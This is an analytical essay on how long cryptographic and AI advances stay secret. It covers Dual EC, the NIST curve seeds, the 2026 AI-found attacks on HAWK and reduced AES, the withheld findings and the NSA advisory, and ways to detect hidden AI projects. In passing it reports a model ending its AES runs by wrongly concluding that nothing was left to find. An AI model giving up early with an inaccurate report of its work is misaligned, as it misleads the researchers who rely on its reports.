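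The scandal concerned Dual EC, a random number generator based on elliptic curves that NSA had got into a US standard. The standard included two points on a curve, $P$ and $Q$. Anyone who knew the number $k$ for which $Q = kP$ could predict the generator's output and so recover users' keys. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, and reports on the Snowden documents in 2013 said that NSA had planted the back door. Even after the warning, other countries' mathematicians could not use the back door, because they did not have $k$. A number like $k$ can stay secret much longer than an idea, because other people cannot find it just by thinking about the same problem.

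### The elliptic-curve seeds

After Dual EC, many people also distrusted the curves that NSA had supplied for US standards around 1997. P-256 and its relatives have the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod{p}$$

and NSA obtained each $b$ by hashing a number called a seed. Nobody knows how to run a hash function backwards, so NSA could not have picked a weak curve first and then found a seed to match. But it could have tried many seeds until it got a curve that only it knew how to break. The standards printed the seeds without saying where they came from.

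Koblitz and Menezes thought this very unlikely. If NSA could break one in $2^{40}$ of the curves that everyone else considered safe, it would have needed to try about $2^{48}$ seeds. But then there would be about $2^{209}$ such weak curves, and nobody outside the agency had found any in 18 years. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described a search that would have worked with only $2^{61}$ weak curves in existence, but would have had to go through about $2^{70}$ candidates.

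Jerry Solinas of NSA told Bernstein in 2014 that the seeds came from hashing a humorous English sentence, but Solinas could not remember the exact wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling it as something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the sentence.

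In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty after their AI model Claude found the answer. Solinas's memory was wrong. NSA had set an ordinary random number generator by the computer's clock and tried its outputs in order until one gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, for example, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes rewriting the procedure and getting the same seeds. He also calculated how much room it left for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if NSA could have chosen any of them as its starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only

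$$63 \text{ million} \times 16 \approx 10^9 \approx 2^{30}$$

choices, about a trillion times too few for the search that Bernstein and Lange described. One puzzle remains, because the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NSA published, and Valsorda could not find a good reason for the missing ones.

The suspicion was therefore almost certainly wrong, and Cook (2026) says in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that it held back adoption of the curves. It had some basis, since NSA really had planted the Dual EC back door. But unlike the German and Japanese staffs, who underestimated the possibility of a hidden break, some of NSA's critics gave it too much weight. Anyone who treats unexplained behaviour by an AI developer as proof of a secret breakthrough could make the same mistake.

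### What sets the lead time

The lead times vary from about two years to sixteen:

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | early 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | under 3½ years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | autumn 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1988–90 | 14–16 years |
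| Attack on SHA-0 (probable) | by 1995 | about 2005 | 10 years |

The best explanation for these differences is the number of capable people who were working in public on the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1% chance of finding the idea in any year. The chance that it stays secret for ten years is then $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ with five people and $0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$ with fifty. Researchers share training and blind spots, so their chances are not independent, but the number of people should still have a large effect.

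Outsiders caught up quickly in public-key cryptography, although few of them worked on cryptography in the 1970s, because they were working on exactly the right problem. After Diffie and Hellman posed it in public, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed little more than a year to find a practical method, whereas GCHQ had needed nearly four years after Ellis's proof. Biham and Shamir also discovered differential cryptanalysis quickly once they took up the problem. It had stayed secret so long mainly because hardly anyone outside had been looking for that kind of attack.

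When a field is busy, several researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time. Three groups independently found that one rare type of elliptic curve was easy to break, and the public learned of the result in 1997. Koblitz and Menezes conclude that if NSA has an idea for attacking post-quantum systems, people outside the agency will probably have a similar one before long.

Secrets may last longer than the table suggests, since it can only include ideas that somebody else eventually found. AI should shorten future lead times if it lets more groups attack the same problem. It began to let more groups do this in 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on two algorithms.

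## The weaknesses AI models found in 2026

Anthropic's researchers published the two attacks on 28 July 2026. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key. An AI model called Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work, and each attack cost about $100,000 to develop. HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard, and the full AES remained secure, so publication endangered nobody. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day, and kept the details secret.

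### The attacks Anthropic published

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. The website's owner signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. HAWK's keys describe a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key is a scrambled description of the grid, and the private key shows how to unscramble it. An attacker who can work out the private key from the public one can forge signatures.

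Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Every lattice has one simple symmetry, because swapping each point for the one directly opposite leaves the grid unchanged. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a further symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could do this for HAWK. According to Anthropic, the symmetry cut the expected cost of attacking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$. On a computer that performs a billion operations a second,

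$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \text{ seconds} \approx 585 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{2^{38}}{10^9} \text{ seconds} \approx 4.6 \text{ minutes}$$

This cuts the computation the attack needs by a factor of about 67 million. The attack roughly halves the exponent that cryptographers usually use to measure strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. Longer keys would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. The larger versions remain impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially with key size.

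HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Claude found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. Several copies of the model worked together, and one of them dropped the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in lattices and mostly advised on organising the project.

AES, like DES, works in repeated rounds. The version Claude attacked normally has ten, and Claude attacked it with seven. Cryptographers often study a cipher with some rounds removed to see how large its safety margin is. In this kind of attack, the attacker computes a huge table in advance and then looks for matches in it. At one stage, the best earlier method had to look up 256 different values. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some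 other improvements it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is still hopeless in practice, because the target would first have to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million billion years. The result matters because a model improved on a line of attack that specialists had been refining for years.

AES's reputation nearly prevented the discovery. Claude ended its first runs by reporting that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas and not to switch to an easier target, and Claude found the fingerprint after three days.

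Anthropic also described attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent:

| Algorithm | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | whole scheme | $2^{64}$ operations | $2^{38}$ operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | impractical | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ message pairs, $2^{86}$ work | under $2^{30}$ messages, under an hour |
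| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | over $2^{70}$ message pairs, $2^{90}$ decryptions | practical |

Some of these results were much easier to check than others. For HAWK and LEA, a researcher can pick a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it, and Anthropic also consulted academics. The Los Alamos paper on AI and security assumed that answers to codebreaking problems are easy to check, which is true of factoring a number but not of the AES attack. A secret programme that found a similar attack would also need skilled people to check whether it was real.

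Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the research in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. When it published, it announced the findings on the public mailing list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that was considering HAWK.

Anthropic and researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin also released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a language model's codebreaking. Outsiders can use it to track how well public models break ciphers, which gives them a minimum estimate for unreleased models. The results don't show whether a laboratory has already used an unreleased model to break a particular cipher. Anthropic raised that possibility in its post, asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

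### From rumour to confirmation

Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October and Google did the same in November, according to Reuters' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI also paused, and Reuters' sources said that all three companies had done so at the NSA's request. The public learned of the pauses only later.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, discussed the proofs the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 25 November he said he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI laboratories were withholding one or more codebreaking "bombshells", as quoted in Faisal's *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption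 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (2026).

According to *KI-Labore halten laut Aaronson Krypto-Durchbrüche zurück* (Schock, 2026), Aaronson wrote two days later that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result that would not endanger current encryption. Aaronson was probably referring to papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November, which describe theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum algorithms. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to anything in use. The papers were unrelated to the findings that the companies were withholding.

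Between Aaronson's second post and those papers, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry would assess new attacks and advise on disclosure (Otto 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced it. When people took the announcement as a hint, he explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not hinting at anything. The group's website listed a "forthcoming" statement, which encouraged more guessing. Meanwhile, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information about a practical threat, and that nobody had confirmed rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers.

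The US government confirmed on 2 December that the rumours had some basis. NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". In a separate *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026), NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice the same day.

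NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also wanted organisations to switch to them faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST seemed to be discussing the published lattice papers and did not address the withheld findings.

The *Financial Times* reported that day that the two companies' models had found the weaknesses behind the NSA warning. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency.

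Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the story in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake would not remove them. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

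### What leaked and what did not

Anthropic had announced in July that it was using AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and its success against cryptography in use did not stay secret for long. Aaronson had heard about it a week before the government's announcement, and journalists soon identified both companies. But by 7 December nobody had published the methods, the dates of discovery or an official list of the algorithms affected.

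By then, many people knew something, including officials in Britain and staff at the internet company Cloudflare, as well as the two companies and the US agencies. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it had received a briefing. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy, and thinks that anyone who talked would risk losing access to the most important news in their field. Bletchley Park relied on oaths and the fear of prosecution, but the threat of being left out of further briefings may be an effective way to keep researchers quiet when they badly want to know the answer.

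The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, but the public record gives some limits for Anthropic. In July it called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found. If it was not hiding stronger ones, it found the withheld weaknesses after 28 July, at most 120 days before Aaronson wrote about them. The October pause suggests that it had found something by then, but NSA could also have asked for the pause as a precaution. No comparable statement limits the date of OpenAI's discovery.

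It is also unclear whether the weaknesses were new to NSA. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say. Whitehouse said the discovery was new, which is some evidence that British intelligence did not already know about the weakness, since his centre is part of GCHQ. But an agency that had been using the weakness for years would have had good reason to say the same.

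### Reading the official advice

Outsiders had so little information that they examined NSA's advice for clues, as they had when the agency lost interest in elliptic curves in 2015. In its new guidance, NSA told operators to record which algorithms they used, and especially to look for any not on its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". NSA's list implicitly covered P-256 and explicitly covered a popular signature method built on another curve of that size. The list did not include RSA, and NSA accepted RSA and P-384 for some purposes while organisations prepared to change. NSA also dropped its usual objection to combining a new post-quantum method with an older curve, apparently because that combination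 was already widely available. Valsorda took this as a sign that NSA was in a great hurry.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The same choices would have appeared in the new document with or without an attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm left off the list is not necessarily insecure.

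The list would be strong evidence only if NSA would have been unlikely to write it otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts with even odds that the discovery concerns 256-bit curves. If NSA would write such a list 90% of the time in that case, but also 60% of the time in other cases because it was repeating old rules, the probability rises only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%$$

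The permission to combine old and new methods is better evidence of urgency, because it reversed earlier advice. It is little help in identifying which algorithm is weak, since NSA might want a quick change for any of several reasons.

Other hints suggested the same thing, but they may not have been independent. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then backed off and told them to follow NSA's guidelines. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. The source may have had direct knowledge or been repeating a conclusion like Valsorda's, which spread quickly among specialists.

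Even if Schneier's source was right, a break may weaken a system without letting anyone read messages. Reducing the number of steps needed to attack P-256 from $2^{128}$ to, say, $2^{100}$ would be a major result, but a network of machines doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key.

Nor does Claude's discovery about the seeds for P-256 settle the question, because a new mathematical attack could affect honestly chosen curves too.

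How organisations changed their own plans is better evidence than the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due sooner. They are unlikely to have taken on so much work for a trivial finding. The British agency also knew about the discovery, but it kept its timetable, under which the most important work should be finished by January 2031, and still recommended a measured approach for most users. Together, these decisions suggest a serious weakness that is expensive to exploit today and may become cheaper. Such a weakness would also fit both American statements of 2 December, since an attack that only a rich state could afford might threaten classified systems without being widespread.

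### What the markets could show

Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so traders had reason to worry. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value and the cryptocurrency Ethereum 15%. The fall mostly reflected how worried traders were after reading the same public warnings as everyone else, though some people treated it as evidence that the curves were broken. An unexplained fall before any rumours appeared would have been better evidence that insiders knew something.

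The joint statement on 5 December had little lasting effect on bitcoin's price. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not say whether elliptic curves were affected, so it gave traders little reason to change their minds about bitcoin.

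Movements of old coins were also ambiguous. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CoinDesk report that on 3 December four bitcoin wallets, inactive for nearly 17 years, each moved 50 coins to newer and safer types of address. The most likely explanation is that a nervous owner moved them. A thief who could forge signatures might also have chosen old wallets, because their owners were less likely to notice. But every theft would leave a public record, so someone who wanted to keep the weakness secret would do better to use it passively, to read intercepted messages.

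### Whether to publish

The dispute over openness involves separate decisions about whether to publish the methods, name the algorithms and continue the research. An argument that holds for one decision may not hold for the others.

There is a strong case for withholding the methods for now, because users cannot replace their cryptography quickly. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and almost seventeen years later some federal domains are still unsigned. Signatures are particularly hard to replace, because an attacker who can forge the old kind can fool a browser or server until it stops accepting that kind, even if it already accepts the new one.

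Replacing a cipher also does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted traffic to read later. Like the Soviet telegrams in the files at Arlington Hall, that traffic will stay as weakly protected as it was when it was sent. Publishing the method for breaking the cipher would let more people read the traffic, but withholding it would not protect the traffic from a government that already has the method.

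The case for hiding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Organisations that cannot adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately need to know whether to move to RSA, to a larger curve or to neither. Soghoian fears they will rush an upgrade comparable to the Y2K preparations, without the years of planning and testing, and break important systems. He argues that cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

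*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people speculated without details, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Naming the algorithms and saying roughly how much security they had lost would have ended some of this speculation.

Even so, naming the algorithm would help an attacker. Claude's early runs on AES stopped because the model treated the problem as hopeless, and a laboratory that knows a weakness exists has a good reason to tell its own model to keep trying. The 2 December announcement already gave every rival some reason to do so. The name would also show them where to look, though many were surely already looking at 256-bit curves after reading Valsorda.

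Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, addressed the third decision in *Fortune* on 4 December. According to Anthropic and OpenAI's statement, Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cite this argument to defend testing their models, while refusing to publish what the tests found. They can consistently do both, because research can continue in private. But they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop attacks on widely used cryptography, and these may hinder the independent cryptographers whose scrutiny Goldwasser's argument depends on.

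Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering stricter controls. The proposals included security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography at AI companies, limits on what commercial users could do, and giving the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies handle such work. Soghoian said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on.

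The drawback of a pause is clearer if rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate is right and Anthropic made its discovery between 28 July and the end of October, Chinese developers would have models of similar ability between late October 2026 and late January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography. Chinese developers might take longer to make the discovery, because they would still have to point those models at the right problem and spend enough on the search, but a pause in American research would not slow them down.

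The proposals could also exclude useful researchers. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might need exemptions, and some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Giving NSA the first look is also a problem because the agency both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. After the Dual EC affair, cryptographers have reason to doubt that it would always put protection first.

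### Two laboratories and one secret

The 2026 findings support the first premise of the argument from codebreaking better than most of the wartime cases. The weaknesses were mathematical, and Anthropic and OpenAI found them without spies or captured codebooks. The July attacks each needed only about $100,000 of computing, although building the model that produced them cost far more. Outsiders cannot judge the second premise, that the advance gives its owner a large advantage, unless they know what an attack costs and which systems it affects.

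These events count against the third premise, that the target does not notice. If Anthropic's July statement was complete, rumours became public within four months, whereas differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least fourteen years. More than one laboratory was working on the problem with similar tools and the same published literature. The joint statement does not say that Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness, so it may not describe a strict rediscovery. Even if they found different weaknesses, neither company was alone in attacking this cryptography.

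However, the companies were not trying to hide the existence of the findings indefinitely. They reported them to the government, which warned users. Most of what the public learned in December came from people who wanted the weak systems replaced. An intelligence agency that wanted to exploit the same discovery would not have warned users, briefed internet companies or changed the algorithms it recommended, so this case is weak evidence of how long such an agency could keep the discovery secret.

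It also shows that several groups can make the same discovery and all keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported their findings to the US government, and neither published its methods after learning of the other's work. If every American laboratory had to show its findings to NSA first, further discoveries in the United States might only add to the number of people keeping the secret. The US government would find a discovery in China harder to control, and the Chinese government would have the same choice between warning users and reading their messages.

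## How long AI advances stay secret

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld cryptographic discoveries that their models had made. The companies have not kept the models themselves secret for as long. In three cases since 2023, outsiders heard about an advance before its developer announced it, and a rival came close to matching it within four months of its release.

### Three recent advances

News reports about a reasoning project at OpenAI, code-named Q*, began in November 2023. In September 2024 the company released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost. R1 cost more than it appeared to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of its underlying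 model, while analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The public learned about Claude Mythos Preview by accident. Anthropic's website software made uploaded files public by default, and nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who searched for them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the files included a draft announcement. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing it.

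Anthropic's lead may have been shorter than the company thought. That April, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response to a leak a few weeks old, so it must already have been close behind.

The third case is OpenAI's model Astra. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, three people told The Information about OpenAI's plans for the model in the same week that Sam Altman demonstrated it to politicians and regulators in Washington. OpenAI soon confirmed the name in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which described proofs by an internal version. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release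 on 3 September, after OpenAI had slowed it to add safety testing. Five days later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement to decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis.

| Advance | Outsiders first heard | Announced or released | A rival came close |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | January 2025 (R1) |
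| Claude Mythos | 26 March 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 (GPT-5.5, in hacking) |
| Astra | just before August 2026 | 1 August (results), 3 September (release) | by 8 September 2026 (unreleased Claude, in mathematics) |

The table omits the date when each advance first worked inside the company, because the companies have not published those dates. We therefore know how long rivals took to respond, but not how long each advance stayed completely secret.

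### How far behind the followers are

Several groups estimate how many months other models lag behind the best ones. Many of these estimates are for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, some of them private. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI measures hacking ability, and Semafor reported AISI's latest figure in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

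| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, October 2025 | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight behind closed, public tests | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed, private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
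| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 | AISI, in Semafor |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

I would give the private tests more weight than the public ones, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Developers' own comparisons deserve the least weight. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it published results from 35 tests it had chosen. The model beat Claude Fable 5 in 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

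A lag can also change quickly. By yaroslavvb's measure, the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 had only just matched Claude 3 Opus. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1, one month later. The two analyses use different tests, so the actual change was probably smaller. But DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason, which suggests that one good idea can close much of a gap once a developer knows it works.

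All these estimates compare released models, while a secret lead depends on what developers have in private. If the leader reaches some level of ability $g$ months before its rival, then waits $h_L$ months to release its model while the rival waits $h_R$, the public sees a lag of $g + h_R - h_L$. The real lead is therefore

$$g = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_R$$

If a rival's public releases trail the leader's by four months, but the leader waits five months to release a model and the rival waits one, the real lead is eight months. American companies have been adding safety tests before release, so their real lead over Chinese developers may be larger than the published figures.

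### How knowledge gets out

Outsiders can learn of an AI advance in several ways, some of which reveal that it exists but not how it was made. Anyone who used o1 could see that reasoning before answering helped it with hard problems, so rivals knew what to try even though OpenAI had not published its training method. The draft announcement of Mythos revealed the model's existence and strengths, but not how Anthropic had trained it.

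Companies also reveal successes on purpose, because impressive results attract customers and researchers. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in August it published Astra's results. Such announcements are selective. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher did say that the company had failed on other major problems, though it had not spent much on each.

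A competitor can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which involves collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The competitor needs access to the answers but does not need to know how the original model learned to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success.

Publication, staff moves and espionage can reveal the method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before researchers published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a finished model. Researchers take such ideas with them when they change employers, and others let them slip in conference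 talks or casual conversation.

The 20 experts consulted for the RAND study thought that attackers at every level of ability could feasibly exploit people to obtain secrets. They answered yes or no for each kind of attack, so their ratings don't measure how often it happens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes some of the strongest attackers, cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can attack a project's computers while also recruiting its employees and tampering with its hardware.

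Companies sometimes reveal their own secrets by accident. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). The code showed how the tool worked but not how Anthropic trained its models. Still, two such accidents within a week suggest that the company's security procedures were not yet as strict as those of a secret weapons programme.

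### What a closed state programme could stop

A state could immediately stop publishing and announcing its AI results. If it also kept its models off the market, outsiders could not study their behaviour or copy their answers. But it would then have to pay for the computing without revenue from customers, and would not learn about the mistakes and unexpected uses that millions of users discover. It could still read everyone else's papers, but its researchers would get less criticism and help from colleagues elsewhere.

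Staff and spies would be harder to control. The two highest of RAND's five security levels require isolated buildings with shielding against stray electronic signals, government vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need a government's help with these measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to reduce productivity more than guarding a model's trained parameters does, because ideas exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. The British chose efficiency over tighter security when they let Bletchley's codebreakers and analysts work side by side.

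Very tight security could also frighten rivals. The sabotage-based deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed requires states to be able to see one another's progress. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for other states to observe its development. A government that can no longer see a rival's progress might wrongly assume that the rival is ahead and attack its project.

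### Finding a secret project

Researchers who study how states could verify an AI treaty have thought more carefully than anyone else about how to find hidden projects. They often recommend human sources but are not very confident that these would work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give human intelligence, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, their highest feasibility rating and think states could set it up in less than a year. They mean only that there is no major technological obstacle. They also assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and have low confidence in most of their ratings. They would rather track AI chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centres.

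*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence "unclear". Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the best ways to find covert projects, but is uncertain how easily states could verify limits on research. It suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and large rewards, modelled on the American programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected for financial offences.

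Fear might also lead insiders to reveal a secret AI project, a motive that few codebreakers had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people working on such a project may be afraid of what they are building.

The number of possible informants depends on how the project works. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a developer that spreads a training run of $10^{26}$ operations over 130 hidden sites. One or two full-time technicians could keep the equipment running, but electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something odd. If two such people visited each site and each had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be

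$$1 - 0.99^{260} \approx 93\%$$

Keeping a secret depends as much on the loyalty of the people who know it as on how many there are. If each of Bletchley Park's 8,955 staff had had even a 0.01% chance per year of informing Germany, the chance of a leak in any given year would have been about 59%. Germany apparently never heard from any of them, so the true chance per person was probably lower still. Someone in a dictatorship whose family would suffer for a leak might be equally reliable.

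Inspectors could search for the sites directly. The same paper estimates that fewer than 30,000 inspections a year, the number the US workplace-safety agency carries out, would usually give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a site they visit and that the government lets them in, which no rival has to do without a treaty. A run a tenth as large might still escape detection.

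Small data centres are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings in satellite images. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can detect sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one study they rely on, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

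Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Human sources are also less useful for smaller sites, which employ fewer people. But sales records limit what a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is the upper limit for a single hidden cluster, but a cluster of that size would still be very large.

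### Advances that never surface

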